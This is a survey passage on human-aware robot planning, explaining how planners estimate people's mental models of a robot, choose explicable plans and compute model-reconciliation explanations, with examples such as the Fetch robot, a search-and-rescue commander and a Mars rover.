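# How a planner learns what people believe about a robot: sources of the human mental model

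## What a robot must know about what people expect of it

Human-aware planning is a branch of artificial intelligence that studies how machines should choose their actions when people are watching or working alongside them. People form beliefs about what a robot can do, what it is trying to achieve and what it has noticed, and they judge its behaviour by those beliefs. To meet or correct these expectations, a robot needs to estimate them. Much of the field's vocabulary comes from Subbarao Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati, 2024) collects the group's work and uses "robot" for any autonomous agent, including software with no body.

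*Explicable Planning as Minimizing Distance from Expected Behavior* (Kulkarni, Vadlamudi and colleagues, 2016) uses a self-driving car changing lanes on a motorway to show how a good plan can alarm someone. Because the car senses and steers better than a person does, its best manoeuvre may be a few sharp, exactly calculated movements. The passenger would have drifted across gradually and assumes that the car drives about as well as they do, so the movements seem reckless.

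### Three models

The car example involves three descriptions. The robot's model (M^R) describes the states, actions, costs and goals the robot plans with, which here include its fast, precise steering. The human task model (M^H) holds the person's own abilities, goals and beliefs about the task, such as how the passenger drives. The mental model of the robot (M_h^R) is what the person believes the robot's model to be. *A Mental-Model Centric Landscape of Human-AI Symbiosis* (Zahedi, Sreedharan and Kambhampati, 2022) uses the superscript for who is described and the subscript for who holds the description, and omits the subscript when the two are the same.

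The robot uses M^R to work out what it can do and at what cost. An approximation of M^H lets it help people unasked or keep out of their way. *Challenges of Human-Aware AI Systems* (Kambhampati, 2019) gives the examples of helping someone complete a goal and not competing with them for the same resource. The robot needs M_h^R to foresee how its behaviour will look to people. Sreedharan and colleagues add that M_h^R is a model of expectation only, so it may contain plans that the robot could never carry out.

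The robot has only an estimate of M_h^R, since the model itself is in the person's head. The more careful papers mark this estimate with a tilde. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati, in *Human-Aware Planning Revisited*, use one symbol for both because the estimate is all the robot can access. This keeps the algorithms tidy but makes it easy to forget that the estimate can be wrong.

The papers use different symbols for M_h^R. Many use M^H, including *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2017), where it stands for the human's approximation of the robot's planning problem. *Plan Explicability and Predictability for Robot Task Planning* (Zhang, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2015) uses M_R with a star.

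Psychologists use the term "theory of mind" for the ability to attribute beliefs and goals to others. Jung (2026), in *Beyond Theory of Mind in Robotics*, traces its systematic study to Premack and Woodruff's work on primates in 1978 and to the false-belief task that Wimmer and Perner published in 1983. In that task, a child watches one character put an object somewhere and leave. A second character moves the object, and the child has to say where the first character will look for it after returning. To answer correctly, the child must distinguish where the first character believes the object is from where it actually is.

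Estimating M_h^R goes one level further, because the robot is estimating a belief about itself. Callaghan, Simmons and Admoni (2026), in *What Do You Think I Think?*, use the term second-order theory of mind for inferring one agent's beliefs about another agent's beliefs. *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners* (2026) writes this as "R thinks that [O thinks that R's goal is G]", where R is the robot, O is an observer and G is a goal.

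Jung doubts that inferring hidden mental states is the right foundation for social robots. Drawing on conversation analysis, Jung argues that people settle what an action means by how they respond to it, so robots should learn to sustain an interaction and repair it when it goes wrong. A wave, for example, becomes a greeting only when somebody responds to it as one. Jung does not dismiss theory of mind, but expects the range of situations it can handle to plateau. The objection is strongest when a person and a robot adjust to each other from moment to moment. It is weaker when somebody judges a whole plan from a passenger seat or a control room, because that person is the detached observer the theory assumes.

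### Planning models

Comparing what the robot will do with what a person expects requires models from which a program can derive plans. Most of this work uses the classical planning model, a tuple ⟨F, A, I, G, C⟩. F is a set of facts that can be true or false, such as "the cup is on the tray", and a state is the set of facts true at a given moment. A is the set of actions. An action has preconditions, which must hold before the robot can take it, and effects, which are the facts it makes true (adds) or false (dels). I is the starting state, G is the set of facts that must hold at the end, and C gives every action a cost. If all the preconditions of action a hold in state s, taking the action produces the new state

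s′ = (s \ dels(a)) ∪ adds(a)

which is the old state with the deleted facts removed and the added ones put in. A valid plan is a sequence of actions leading from I to a state where G holds. Its cost is the sum of its actions' costs, and it is optimal if no valid plan is cheaper. Researchers usually write such models in PDDL, a standard planning language.

Kulkarni and colleagues tested their method on a delivery robot that carries parcels, electronic devices and drinks on a tray. When it has a drink and a device to deliver, the optimal plan in M^R is to take both at once. In the model of what people expect, carrying a cup next to a device has a higher cost because the drink might spill, so the optimal plan is to make separate trips. The two models differ here in the cost of one action, but a person can also be wrong about a precondition, an effect or the starting state.

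### Choosing a plan that people expect

A robot with an estimate of M_h^R can look for an explicable plan, meaning one close to what the person expects given a known goal. Zhang and colleagues introduced the idea with a robot told to darken a room. It can adjust the blinds, switch off the lights or break the bulbs, and if it has trouble moving around, which the people present may not realise, breaking the bulbs may be the cheapest option. They proposed that the robot should choose the plan π that minimises

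cost(π) + α · dist(π, π_h)

where π_h is the plan the person anticipates and α sets how much the difference between the two plans matters. A person will often accept any of several plans as normal, so Sreedharan and colleagues measure the distance D to the nearest one:

E(π, M_h^R) ∝ −min D(π, π′), taken over all plans π′ that the person expects

The explicability score E is highest when the robot's plan matches one of the expected plans, and it falls as the plan's distance from the nearest expected plan grows. In the book, the proportionality sign stands for any function that rises as this distance shrinks. In the experiments by Kulkarni and colleagues, the expected plans are the optimal plans of M_h^R.

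How the distance between plans is measured matters a great deal. The simplest measure in that study is one minus the share of actions that two plans have in common, ignoring order. In one plan from its driving test, the car signals left and then makes three sideways moves into the next lane. In another, it makes the three moves first and signals afterwards. Drivers find the late signal baffling, but the distance between the plans on this measure is zero because they contain the same actions. A step-by-step comparison of the states the car passes through distinguishes them. Kulkarni and colleagues combined both measures with a third, based on which actions make later actions possible, and fitted a regression from all three to scores that people had given to sample plans.

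A planner needs M^R even if it has a perfect copy of M_h^R, because the plan people expect may be impossible for the robot or have a prohibitive cost. Even when the robot can do what people expect, doing so can increase the plan's cost. In the delivery tests, every explicable plan had a higher cost than the optimal one because the robot had to go back and forth. In the driving tests, 7 of the 13 explicable plans had a higher cost. The ten people who judged the driving plans scored the explicable version higher on all 13 problems, which suggests that the extra cost brought some benefit, though the panel was small and the tests were in simulation.

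Explicability assumes that the person knows the robot's goal. When they don't, the relevant property is legibility, which *A Bayesian Account of Measures of Interpretability in Human-AI Interaction* (2020) describes as making the real goal seem as probable as possible to someone considering several possible goals.

### Explaining by changing the person's model

The other use of M_h^R is explanation. Kambhampati's example is a search robot whose human commander is away from the scene but has the same map as the robot. Fallen debris blocks the shortest path, which the commander expects the robot to take. The robot could clear the debris and take the expected path, but this behavior would be slow, though explicable. It could also take the best remaining route and explain to the commander that the shortest path is blocked.

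The message works because it changes M_h^R. Chakraborti and colleagues, in the 2017 paper, named this approach model reconciliation: the robot explains its plan by telling the person facts about its own model until the plan makes sense in the updated mental model. In the strict version, "makes sense" means "is optimal". If 𝓔 is the set of facts communicated, π must satisfy

C(π, M_h^R + 𝓔) = C*(M_h^R + 𝓔)

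where the left side is the cost of the robot's plan in the updated mental model and the right side is the cost of the best plan there. Sending the whole of M^R would always meet this condition, but nobody wants to read a robot's entire model, so the usual aim is a minimally complete explanation, the cheapest set of facts that does the job. The condition also assumes that the person can work out the best plan as well as the planner can, and Chakraborti and colleagues acknowledge the assumption.

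Earlier planners mostly explained decisions in terms of their own model, which the 2017 paper calls a soliloquy. *Causal-based approaches to explain and learn from self-extension* (2026), a review, similarly argues that such explanations are valid only for listeners who already know the robot's internal model intimately. Reconciliation instead selects facts that the person lacks, so the planner needs to know which facts those are.

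A robot can combine explaining its plan with behaving as people expect. *Human-Aware Planning Revisited* has the robot minimise the length of the explanation plus α times the extra cost of its plan over the optimum. A high α keeps the robot close to its optimal plan and makes it explain more, while a low α lets it behave more as people expect and explain less. In either case, it has to evaluate the plan in the person's model as well as in its own.

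### Why the person's model is hard to obtain

The 2017 paper states that the human's model is not directly available to the robot and would have to be learned, perhaps in a different form and at a different level of detail from the robot's own. It then assumes that the robot has the model in PDDL, so that it can concentrate on generating explanations. This is the known-model assumption, that the robot has the person's mental model exactly, in advance and in its own notation. The assumption is a reasonable way to isolate one problem, but anyone building a robot still has to replace it.

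For simple movement, a planner may be able to assume what people expect instead of learning it. Sreedharan and colleagues note that people can be presumed to expect a moving robot to go in a straight line where it can. Tasks have no such universal default. Zhang and colleagues describe the person's understanding of the robot as "inherently hidden" and difficult to convey, and say it may even be represented differently from the robot's own model.

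Records of how people do a task themselves are often plentiful, but in general they cannot be used to learn M_h^R, according to a footnote in the sixth chapter of the book by Sreedharan and colleagues. Such records carry information about M^H, the model people act from, but none about what they believe of the robot. Two passengers might drive identically even though one thinks the car can see through fog and the other thinks it cannot see in rain. The footnote includes an exception for self-centred people, who assume the robot's model is the same as their own, and the alarmed passenger in the lane change is one of them. But a driving record does not show which passengers make that assumption.

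Research on self-driving cars suggests that how people want a car to drive can differ from how they drive themselves. *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?* (Basu, Yang and colleagues, 2018) found that people tend to prefer a car that drives significantly more defensively than they do. A 46-question survey at Florida Atlantic University, reported in *Do Passengers Want Self-Driving Cars to Behave More or Less Like Them?*, similarly found that most respondents preferred a less aggressive version of their own driving. Respondents with at least some trust in the technology expected behaviour close to their own.

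These findings are mainly about what people prefer a robot to do, not what they believe about it. "Expect" can mean either what someone thinks a car will do or what they think it ought to do, and research on explicability does not always separate the two. Kulkarni and colleagues built their model of drivers' expectations partly from a questionnaire about what an autonomous car should do, for instance whether it should signal before changing lanes. All 20 respondents said that it should. A planner can use such answers to predict which behaviour will look proper, but they do not show that anyone holds a false belief about the car, and model reconciliation has nothing to correct unless someone does.

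Behaviour directed at the robot is more promising evidence. Zahedi and colleagues point out that people draw on M_h^R when they advise or teach a robot, since what they choose to teach depends on what they think it already knows. Callaghan and colleagues used this in a card-sorting task, where a person taught a virtual learner a hidden rule by placing cards in bins and the learner replied with its current guess at the rule. One version of the learner also tracked what the teacher seemed to think it knew. It weighted several candidate models of the teacher by how well they predicted the cards the teacher placed, and spoke up when the teacher appeared to misjudge its knowledge. In data from 30 participants, people chose more informative cards for this learner than for learners without the second-order model. However, the researchers had written the candidate models beforehand around two known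 biases in human reasoning, so the models would not have covered a teacher who was mistaken in some other way.

Asking people directly gives results that are hard to compare, because each method rests on different assumptions about what a mental model is. In a workshop proposal, Sanchez, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *[MM/AI] Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction*, list interviews, thinking aloud, prediction tests, free drawing and card sorting among the methods researchers use to draw out people's mental models of AI systems. They give the example of a programmer who wrongly believes that a coding agent cannot read the files named in a project's ignore list, and who may therefore send sensitive data to an outside company. A planner could use a belief that specific, because it corresponds to a single precondition in M_h^R. A rating of how well the programmer understands the agent would be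 much less useful.

Kambhampati describes a spectrum of models a robot might learn, from full causal specifications such as PDDL to shallow, correlational ones. A shallow model may accurately predict that a step will puzzle someone without representing why. Anyone assessing a source of M_h^R therefore has to ask what data it needs, whether a robot could realistically collect them, and whether the source identifies a specific false belief or only predicts a reaction. Because an explanation is meant to change what the person thinks, they also have to ask whether the source can predict how the reaction would change after a message that nobody has sent yet.

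## Models written by hand: the Fetch robot and the search-and-rescue commander

The simplest way to get M_h^R is for a researcher to write it. In the 2017 paper, Chakraborti and colleagues wrote one for an imagined operator of Fetch, a mobile robot with an arm and a torso that moves up and down. Fetch has to tuck in its arm and lower its torso before it drives, which is not obvious to the operator. An operator who thinks these steps are unnecessary can tip the robot over. The book by Sreedharan and colleagues repeats the example and includes a photograph of a Fetch whose head fractured in such an accident.

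### Two models of one robot

The models differ in how they define two actions, moving and tucking.

| Action | Robot's model (M^R) | Person's mental model (M_h^R) |
|---|---|---|
| Move from x to y | Preconditions: robot at x, arm tucked, torso lowered. Effects: robot at y and no longer at x | Precondition: robot at x. Effects: robot at y and no longer at x |
| Tuck | No preconditions. Effects: arm tucked, torso lowered | No preconditions. Effect: arm tucked |
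| Crouch | No preconditions. Effect: torso lowered | No preconditions. Effect: torso lowered |

In both models, the robot starts at location 1 with an empty hand and a block beside it, and the goal is to have the block at location 2. The robot's best plan is to pick up the block, tuck its arm, move and put the block down. It doesn't need a separate crouch, because tucking also lowers the torso so that the arm can rest on the base. The person expects the robot to pick up the block, move and put it down.

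Suppose the best plan is the one with the fewest actions. The robot's four-action plan would also work in M_h^R, but the best plan there has only three, so the tuck looks unnecessary. The models differ on three facts: moving requires a tucked arm, moving requires a lowered torso, and tucking lowers the torso. The robot could explain all three, but it only needs to tell the person that moving requires a tucked arm.

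### Searching for the smallest explanation

Chakraborti and colleagues find that fact automatically by searching through models instead of plans. A function Γ turns each model into a set of labelled facts. The label "move-has-precondition-hand-tucked", for example, belongs to Γ(M^R) but not to Γ(M_h^R). Other labels cover the starting state, the goal, and the effects and costs of actions.

The input to the search is a model reconciliation problem, ⟨π\*, ⟨M^R, M_h^R⟩⟩, where π\* is a plan that is optimal in the robot's model. If M̂ is the person's model after an explanation 𝓔, the minimally complete explanation is

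𝓔_MCE = arg min |Γ(M̂) Δ Γ(M_h^R)|, subject to C(π\*, M̂) = C\*(M̂)

Δ denotes the facts that are in only one of the two sets, so the formula minimises the number of changes to the person's model. The constraint is the condition for model reconciliation given earlier. A plan that fails to reach the goal has infinite cost.

The search itself is a version of A\*, a standard method that explores the cheapest options first. It uses the hand-written model at every step:

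1. The search starts from Γ(M_h^R) and an empty explanation. It also computes the plan that the person expects, which is an optimal plan of M_h^R.
2. It takes the model with the fewest changes so far and finds the cost of the best plan there. Apart from those changes, everything in this model is what the researcher wrote.
3. If the robot's plan has the same cost as the best plan, the search stops and returns the changes as the explanation.
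4. Otherwise it makes new models, each with one more change. A change either adds a fact that is true in M^R or removes one that is not. The available changes are the differences between M^R and M_h^R, so if the researcher wrongly credited the person with knowing a fact, the search can never propose telling them.
5. The search returns to step 2. Among models with equally few changes, it first tries changes to actions that appear in the robot's plan or in the plan the person would now expect.

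Every change counts equally in the basic version, though a designer can make changes to some facts count more than others. Because each change has to agree with M^R, the robot can't explain itself with something it believes is false. Chakraborti and colleagues point out that without this restriction, the same search could produce lies.

For Fetch, the search succeeds after a single change. The table gives the three possible single changes, along with two pairs that matter later.

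| Facts added to M_h^R | Best plan in the updated model | Cost of the best plan | Cost of the robot's plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Pick up, move, put down | 3 | 4 |
| Moving requires a tucked arm | Pick up, tuck, move, put down | 4 | 4 |
| Moving requires a lowered torso | Pick up, crouch, move, put down | 4 | ∞ |
| Tucking lowers the torso | Pick up, move, put down | 3 | 4 |
| Moving requires a tucked arm and a lowered torso | Pick up, tuck, crouch, move, put down | 5 | ∞ |
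| Moving requires a lowered torso, and tucking lowers it | Pick up, crouch or tuck, move, put down | 4 | 4 |

A minimally complete explanation can stop working when the person learns more. Suppose the robot has explained that moving requires a tucked arm, and the operator later finds out that it also requires a lowered torso. The operator still doesn't know that tucking lowers the torso, so they think the robot should tuck and crouch, and the original plan looks wrong to them. Chakraborti and colleagues therefore define a minimally monotonic explanation, the smallest one that keeps working whatever other true facts the person learns. In this example it takes two facts, such as the pair in the last row. It's harder to find because the search has to check that the explanation would still work if the person learned any of the remaining differences.

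The 2017 paper tests the search on three standard planning domains. The researchers created the human models by randomly deleting preconditions and effects from the robot's actions, so the simulated person doesn't know some of them but never believes in a requirement that doesn't exist. With ten deletions in Blocksworld, a domain about stacking blocks, the minimally complete explanations contained two or three facts. With five deletions in Logistics, they contained four or five, so little could be left out.

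The search time grew steeply with the number of differences, from about 18 seconds with three differences to nearly two hours with ten on one Blocksworld problem. An approximate version replaces the test for optimality with quicker checks, such as whether the plan reaches the goal and whether each action contributes something. On two Logistics problems it took about 36 seconds instead of 95 or more, but it returned three facts where the exact search had returned five. After such an explanation, the person may still think of a plan that seems better than the robot's.

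### A commander with an old map

The researchers invented the operator's beliefs in the Fetch example. In the group's other standard example, a search robot has some grounds for knowing what its absent commander believes. In *Foundations of Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Sreedharan, Chakraborti and Kambhampati, 2021), the robot and the commander both start with a building's blueprint. Their models diverge as the robot explores the building after a disaster, because rubble has closed some routes and collapsed walls have opened others.

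In one scenario, the robot's best route runs through a passage that is closed on the commander's map. The robot only has to report that the passage is now open, which makes the route optimal on the updated map. It can leave out the rubble because the remaining differences between the maps don't affect this plan.

The known-model assumption is easier to defend here because the robot has the commander's original map and a record of its own messages. It can calculate

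M_h^R = blueprint + every fact the robot has reported

and anything else it has discovered is something the commander hasn't been told. Nobody needs to question the commander or study their behaviour.

The calculation is only right if the robot is the commander's sole source of information and the commander has taken in and remembered every message. Other people or robots in the building may also be reporting. The commander can also learn by watching the robot. If it drives down a corridor that is blocked on the commander's map, the commander can conclude that the corridor is clear without being told. Chakraborti and colleagues noticed this possibility in a 2018 empirical study, when some participants gave explanations that the researchers' algorithms would not have produced. They suggest that a robot explaining something it has already done could leave out facts the commander could infer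 from watching.

A blueprint also doesn't show what the robot can do. In another scenario from the 2021 paper, the commander doesn't know that the robot can no longer use its hands. The robot can't deduce this from the shared map, and the paper treats the commander's model as partly known.

### Giving people a map to believe

The 2018 study put people into a simulated version of this scenario. The models differed only in the location of the debris. The researchers considered "only known models" and did not evaluate learned ones.

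In the first part, 22 people explained the robot's plans. Each saw the true map with a route drawn on it, next to a teammate's outdated map. They had to mark changes on the teammate's map that would show the route to be correct and optimal. Twelve could give as much information as they liked, and they mostly reported every difference between the maps. The other ten were told to use as little information as possible, and most of their explanations were minimally complete. So people can produce explanations of this kind, but they don't necessarily do so unprompted. Sreedharan and colleagues, who report the study again in the 2021 paper, acknowledge that the instructions steered participants towards marking map differences. Participants could also see the teammate's map, so they didn't have to guess what was on it.

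In the second part, 27 people took the commander's role. Each worked through 12 maps, and the researchers told them that the robot's map might differ from theirs. For each map, participants asked for the robot's plan and judged whether it was optimal or merely workable. They could ask for an explanation, given as a set of changes to their own map, or they could pass. Participants earned 50 points for a correct judgement and lost 20 for a wrong one, and each explanation deducted 5. The researchers also announced a 400-point penalty for accepting a plan that the robot couldn't carry out, which discouraged guessing even though there were no such plans. Participants received $10 and a bonus of up to $10 based on their score.

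When participants asked about one of the robot's optimal plans, they received one of three types of explanation at random: a minimally complete one, a list of every difference between the maps, or a "plan patch" covering only the actions in the plan. A plan patch shows that a plan will work, but it may not rule out a better one. With each type, a large majority of those who asked judged the plan correctly. They could also tell when a plan patch had not shown that the plan was optimal. This is good evidence that people can use a list of model differences to evaluate a route, at least on small maps with money at stake.

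The evidence about their beliefs is weaker. The researchers chose what was on each participant's map, so they could write down M_h^R exactly. But a participant who took the warning seriously would have believed only that a corridor was open on a map that might be wrong. About a third of the time, participants asked for an explanation even when the plan was optimal on their map. The researchers attribute this to the scoring, which rewarded caution, and to the effort of comparing routes, but doubt about the map would have had the same effect.

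Participants also sometimes didn't ask for an explanation when the theory predicts that they should. Sreedharan and colleagues report that this happened in about 40% of the cases where the plan was suboptimal on the participant's map. They think the most likely reason is that people can't always work out the best plan. They analysed the accuracy of judgements only from participants who had asked for explanations, because the others might have been using a different model from the one on the screen. If so, showing people a map is not enough to determine what they believe, even in an experiment built around that map.

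The study therefore can't show how well the method would work for people whose beliefs the experiment didn't set. A real commander may have read only part of the blueprint, and may have picked up ideas about robots on earlier missions. A planner would have to estimate those beliefs before choosing an explanation, which the study didn't require. The study also covered only mistakes about the building, not mistakes about the robot's body like the Fetch operator's. The algorithm treats both kinds of mistake the same way, but people may not. The 2021 paper mentions an earlier experiment in which people interpreted logically equivalent explanations differently and tended to prefer facts about the effects of actions.

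### The case for and against writing the model

The strongest argument for a hand-written model is that it allows proofs. If M_h^R is correct and the person plans as well as the planner does, the exact search always returns the shortest explanation that makes the plan optimal for them. There is no such guarantee with a predictor trained on people's reactions. The planner can also calculate how much avoiding an explanation would add to the plan's cost. In the 2018 study, the robot's optimal plans had an average cost of 5.5 and needed explanations of 2.5 facts on average. Plans that already looked optimal on the participant's map needed no explanation but had a cost of 16. Compromise plans had a cost of 8.5 and needed one fact.

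Hand-written models also make the theory easier to test. The researchers could see that 40% of the expected requests were missing only because they had fixed a model that let them predict when people should ask. With a learned model, they could have blamed the discrepancy on poor learning. In some workplaces, the model is also close to an existing record, such as a floor plan or a message log. Using that record takes little work and doesn't require the robot to collect data about anyone.

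Outside such workplaces, somebody has to write a second planning model alongside the robot's own and revise it whenever the person learns something. Asking the person to supply this model isn't much better. *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (2026) calls expecting this "not realistic" in assistive robotics because people find it cumbersome to state their whole mental model.

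Another difficulty is that PDDL notation suits planners but doesn't necessarily describe how an operator thinks. Sreedharan and colleagues acknowledge in the 2021 paper that ["there is, of course, no PDDL inside the human's head"]. They define M_h^R as a copy of the robot's own planning problem, altered to match what the robot thinks the person believes. They also assume that each action in one model corresponds to an action in the other, so Fetch's operator already knows of an action called "tuck" and is wrong only about what it does. An operator who has never thought of the arm and the torso as connected to driving might need a different kind of explanation.

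The most serious objection is that the method never checks M_h^R against the person. If the model is wrong, the planner gives no warning and still returns an explanation that is provably minimal for the model as written, but not necessarily for the person. The group treats exact knowledge of the person's model as a starting point. The 2021 paper says this knowledge is "hard to achieve in practice", and the book by Sreedharan and colleagues calls it a strong assumption and moves on to methods that need less information.

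### Recent work

Sarwar's doctoral thesis, *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2025), still assumes that the human model is given. It applies model reconciliation to systems that combine discrete steps with continuously changing quantities, such as battery charge. The chapter on reconciliation, which builds on a 2023 conference paper, deals with explaining to a person why a task they believe can be done is impossible. The chapter's formal definition begins with a given human model.

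Sarwar's main example is a warehouse robot that has to carry a box across a grid of cells. The battery holds 10 units of charge, and the person believes that crossing each cell uses 2. The goal is at least six moves away, so the person expects the robot to stop at a charging station. The first route they expect passes through a cell they don't know is blocked, and the robot reports the obstacle. The next route crosses an oil spill, where each cell uses 4 units and the battery would run out before the robot reached the charger. The robot reports this too, and the exchange continues until the human model contains no workable plans.

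The "person" who proposes these routes is a program that searches the human model. Sarwar assumes that places have the same names in both models, and that the person can be wrong only about which places are accessible and how continuous quantities such as charge behave. Under these assumptions, the method can work through every plan the person might suggest, which took an average of about 23 minutes in the tests. The method couldn't correct a person who had misunderstood the goal.

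Other recent authors have moved away from the assumption. The 2026 paper on assistive robotics uses a language model to predict where the person's beliefs differ from the robot's, without writing out M_h^R. *Structured State Reconciliation for Human-AI Task Handover* (2026) points out that work on model reconciliation also assumes that the true state of the world is known in advance and stays the same. Its method reconciles reports about the state of a task and records where each piece of information came from. In the search-and-rescue example, if the building is still collapsing, the robot's map and the commander's may both be out of date, and an explanation that makes them agree could leave both wrong.

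## Assuming a typical user, or asking the person

A designer who can't write down what a particular person believes may still be able to guess what a typical person doesn't know. The crudest guess is that the person knows nothing, which the book by Sreedharan and colleagues represents with an empty model. Someone who knows of no preconditions thinks every plan would work, so anything the robot says about its limits is new to them. But an empty model doesn't help a robot choose an explicable plan, because it lacks even a goal, so the optimal plan is to do nothing.

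### Leaving facts out

A less extreme prototype is an abstraction of the robot's model, meaning a copy with some facts missing. *Hierarchical Expertise Level Modeling for User Specific Contrastive Explanations* (Sreedharan, Srivastava and Kambhampati, 2018) introduced this approach, known as HELM, to represent people with different levels of expertise. The simplest version comes from a longer article by the same researchers, *Using state abstractions to compute personalized contrastive explanations for AI agent behavior* (2021). The designer picks a set Λ of facts that the person may be unaware of and deletes them from the starting state, the goal and every action. For an action a with preconditions pre(a), this gives

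pre′(a) = pre(a) \ Λ, adds′(a) = adds(a) \ Λ, dels′(a) = dels(a) \ Λ

Their main example is a rover that collects rocks. Here, Λ contains only the fact "battery above 75%".

| Action | Rover's model | Abstraction |
|---|---|---|
| Sample a rock | Needs: at the site, storage empty, battery above 75%. Effects: has a sample, storage full, battery no longer above 75% | Needs: at the site, storage empty. Effects: has a sample, storage full |
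| Recharge at the lander | Needs: at the lander. Effect: battery above 75% | Needs: at the lander. No effect |

The rover plans to drive to its lander, recharge, drive to the rocks and take a sample. In the abstraction, recharging achieves nothing, so the detour looks pointless. But the plan still works there, as does every plan that works in M^R, because deleting facts can only remove requirements. So a person whose model is an abstraction will never think a workable plan is impossible, but may think an impossible one would work.

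### What "why not Q?" reveals

HELM waits for the person to name a plan of this second kind by asking "Why P and not Q?", where P is the robot's plan and Q is the alternative the person expected. For the rover, Q might be to drive straight to the rocks and take the sample.

The designer has listed the facts that people may be missing: three battery thresholds, whether the storage is full and whether the solar panels are active. Leaving out different combinations of these gives a lattice of candidate models, from the rover's own to the most abstract. If people only suggest plans they think would work, the question rules out every candidate in which Q fails. Seven candidates remain. The rover doesn't need to know which of them is right. It can consider just the two most abstract, because a fact that makes Q fail in an abstract model also makes it fail in a more detailed one.

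The robot then looks for the set of missing facts that makes Q fail and takes the least effort to explain. Here it only has to explain the 75% threshold. An engineer might have asked why the rover doesn't drive to the rocks and charge from its solar cells there. Because the engineer has already taken the battery into account, the robot would explain that the solar panels aren't active.

On problems from a standard rover benchmark, answering one such question took fewer than four changes to the person's model on average, while supplying every missing fact took about 169. The researchers generated the alternative plans from models in the lattice, which guaranteed that the prototype was correct.

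The wording of a question can also show how technical the answer should be. In *Hierarchical Expertise-Level Modeling for User Specific Robot-Behavior Explanations* (2018), another version of the HELM paper, a Fetch robot puts away groceries but relies on a person to place a jar of sugar on a high shelf. A naive user who asks why the robot doesn't finish the job itself is told that it can't reach. An expert who suggests a particular grasp is told that gripping the jar that low would make the robot hit the table.

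The 2021 article includes a small test of whether less detail helps. Twenty-eight students played a puzzle game in which they had to turn on a switch before pushing a box, without being told what any action required. After an invalid move, half of them saw the complete model and half saw an abstraction of it. The abstraction group finished in 164 seconds on average, compared with 201 for the other group, and reported about half the mental demand. This supports giving people less to read, but the study barely tests how to estimate what they know, because the program chose the abstraction based on the failed move and the researchers had told no one the rules.

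A person may also ask "why not Q?" because they haven't worked out the consequences of facts they already know. *Explain it as simple as possible, but no simpler* (Sreedharan, Srivastava and Kambhampati, 2025) addresses this gap in reasoning with simplified models. For example, a robot chef that can't bake a cake explains why using a model that leaves out its motion constraints and the chance of slips, but keeps the fact that mixing requires a whisk it doesn't have. A simplified model can help whether the person lacks facts or hasn't reasoned through them, so a satisfied user doesn't prove that the robot was right about what they didn't know.

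HELM also depends on somebody asking. *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots* (2025) uses a simpler prototype, a list of the actions a user expects next, which can trigger an explanation unprompted. If the robot does something else, it explains. The list can differ between users, since the person who told the robot to clean the kitchen knows why it is heading there and a housemate may not. However, the list only identifies the surprising action. The explanation's content comes from the robot's own beliefs and intentions, for example that the dishwasher door is closed and the robot is going to open it.

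### When the person is wrong, not just uninformed

If an observer believes that rocks block the rover's way to the lander, the rover's plan fails in the observer's model. This could not happen if the observer's model were an abstraction of the rover's.

Sreedharan and colleagues show in the 2021 article that the robot can still refute Q. An impossible plan fails in M^R because some precondition isn't met when the robot needs it. The robot can explain whether that fact is true at the start and list every action that requires, adds or deletes it. Once the person has this right, Q fails in their model too, whatever else they have wrong. The designer has to treat every fact as one the person might be wrong about, and the person's model can't contain facts that the robot's model lacks. The explanation may also be much longer, because it includes what the person already understands about the fact.

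The question no longer shows how much the person knows, because Q may come from a mistake rather than a gap in their knowledge. Refuting Q also doesn't justify P, since the observer could accept that the rover needs to recharge and still think it will never reach the lander. The book suggests letting people ask about any step they think is invalid and answering those questions separately.

### One prototype for different robots

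A study of household robots suggests that people start with beliefs that an empty model would leave out. Kopecka and Such (2025), in *The Influence of Human-like Appearance on Expected Robot Explanations*, showed 180 people in the UK a picture of one of three robots. HSR is a machine with a single gripper arm, Nao is a humanoid, and Nadine looks much like a woman. They score about 10, 46 and 97 on a standard 100-point scale of human-like appearance. All participants read the same description of the robot's job and wrote the explanations they would expect the robot to give for ten actions.

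Most of the explanations (64% for HSR, 72% for Nao and 74% for Nadine) credited the robot with perceiving, thinking or wanting something. Participants had seen only a picture and a short description, yet they wrote that a robot "saw creases in the fabric" or had learned when its owner drinks coffee. A real robot may have neither ability. A designer who assumes an empty mental model would overlook such beliefs, and HELM can't fully correct them.

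The study supports using one prototype as a starting point for all three robots, with some adjustments. Human-like appearance correlated only weakly with the number of these mental explanations (ρ = 0.18). However, people mentioned sensors and scanning more often for HSR than for the other two robots, and the more human the robot looked, the less often they expected it to cite an instruction from its user. A prototype built for HSR might therefore wrongly assume that Nadine's owner expects to hear "because you asked me to".

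These differences are tentative. The study was exploratory and didn't correct for multiple tests. It also used only one robot for each level of human likeness, so something about Nadine other than its human likeness could explain the results. Finally, it measured what people expected to hear, which is only indirect evidence of what they believe. For example, "it saw the creases" and "its sensors detected the creases" describe much the same ability.

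### Asking about one belief at a time

A robot can list the beliefs it is unsure about and ask the person, instead of assuming a typical user. *Handling Model Uncertainty and Multiplicity in Explanations via Model Reconciliation* (Sreedharan, Chakraborti and Kambhampati, 2018) develops this approach for the search-and-rescue robot. The robot is unsure about four of the commander's beliefs: one about each of two passages, one about whether the robot can use its hands, and one about whether clearing rubble requires them. This gives 2⁴ = 16 candidate models.

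One option is a conformant explanation, a single message that makes the plan optimal in all sixteen models. The search only has to check two models, the one where the goal is easiest to reach and the one where it is hardest. If the plan works in the hardest model, it works in all of them, and if no other plan is better in the easiest model, none is better in the rest. In the example, the message contains three facts, one of which the commander already knew, that clearing rubble takes a hand. Sreedharan and colleagues warn in the book that such superfluous information can be annoying and may reduce trust.

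Their alternative is a conditional explanation, in which the robot asks the person about the beliefs it is unsure of and explains only if the answer calls for it. In the book's example, the robot asks the commander whether she knows that the path from P1 to P4 has collapsed. She says yes. The plan is now optimal in every remaining candidate model, so the robot has nothing to explain. If she had thought the path was clear, the robot would have gone back to the full conformant explanation.

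An ordinary search would avoid this question because it counts the cost of both possible answers. The researchers therefore discount the more expensive one, giving a question the cost

min(h₁, h₂) + γ · max(h₁, h₂)

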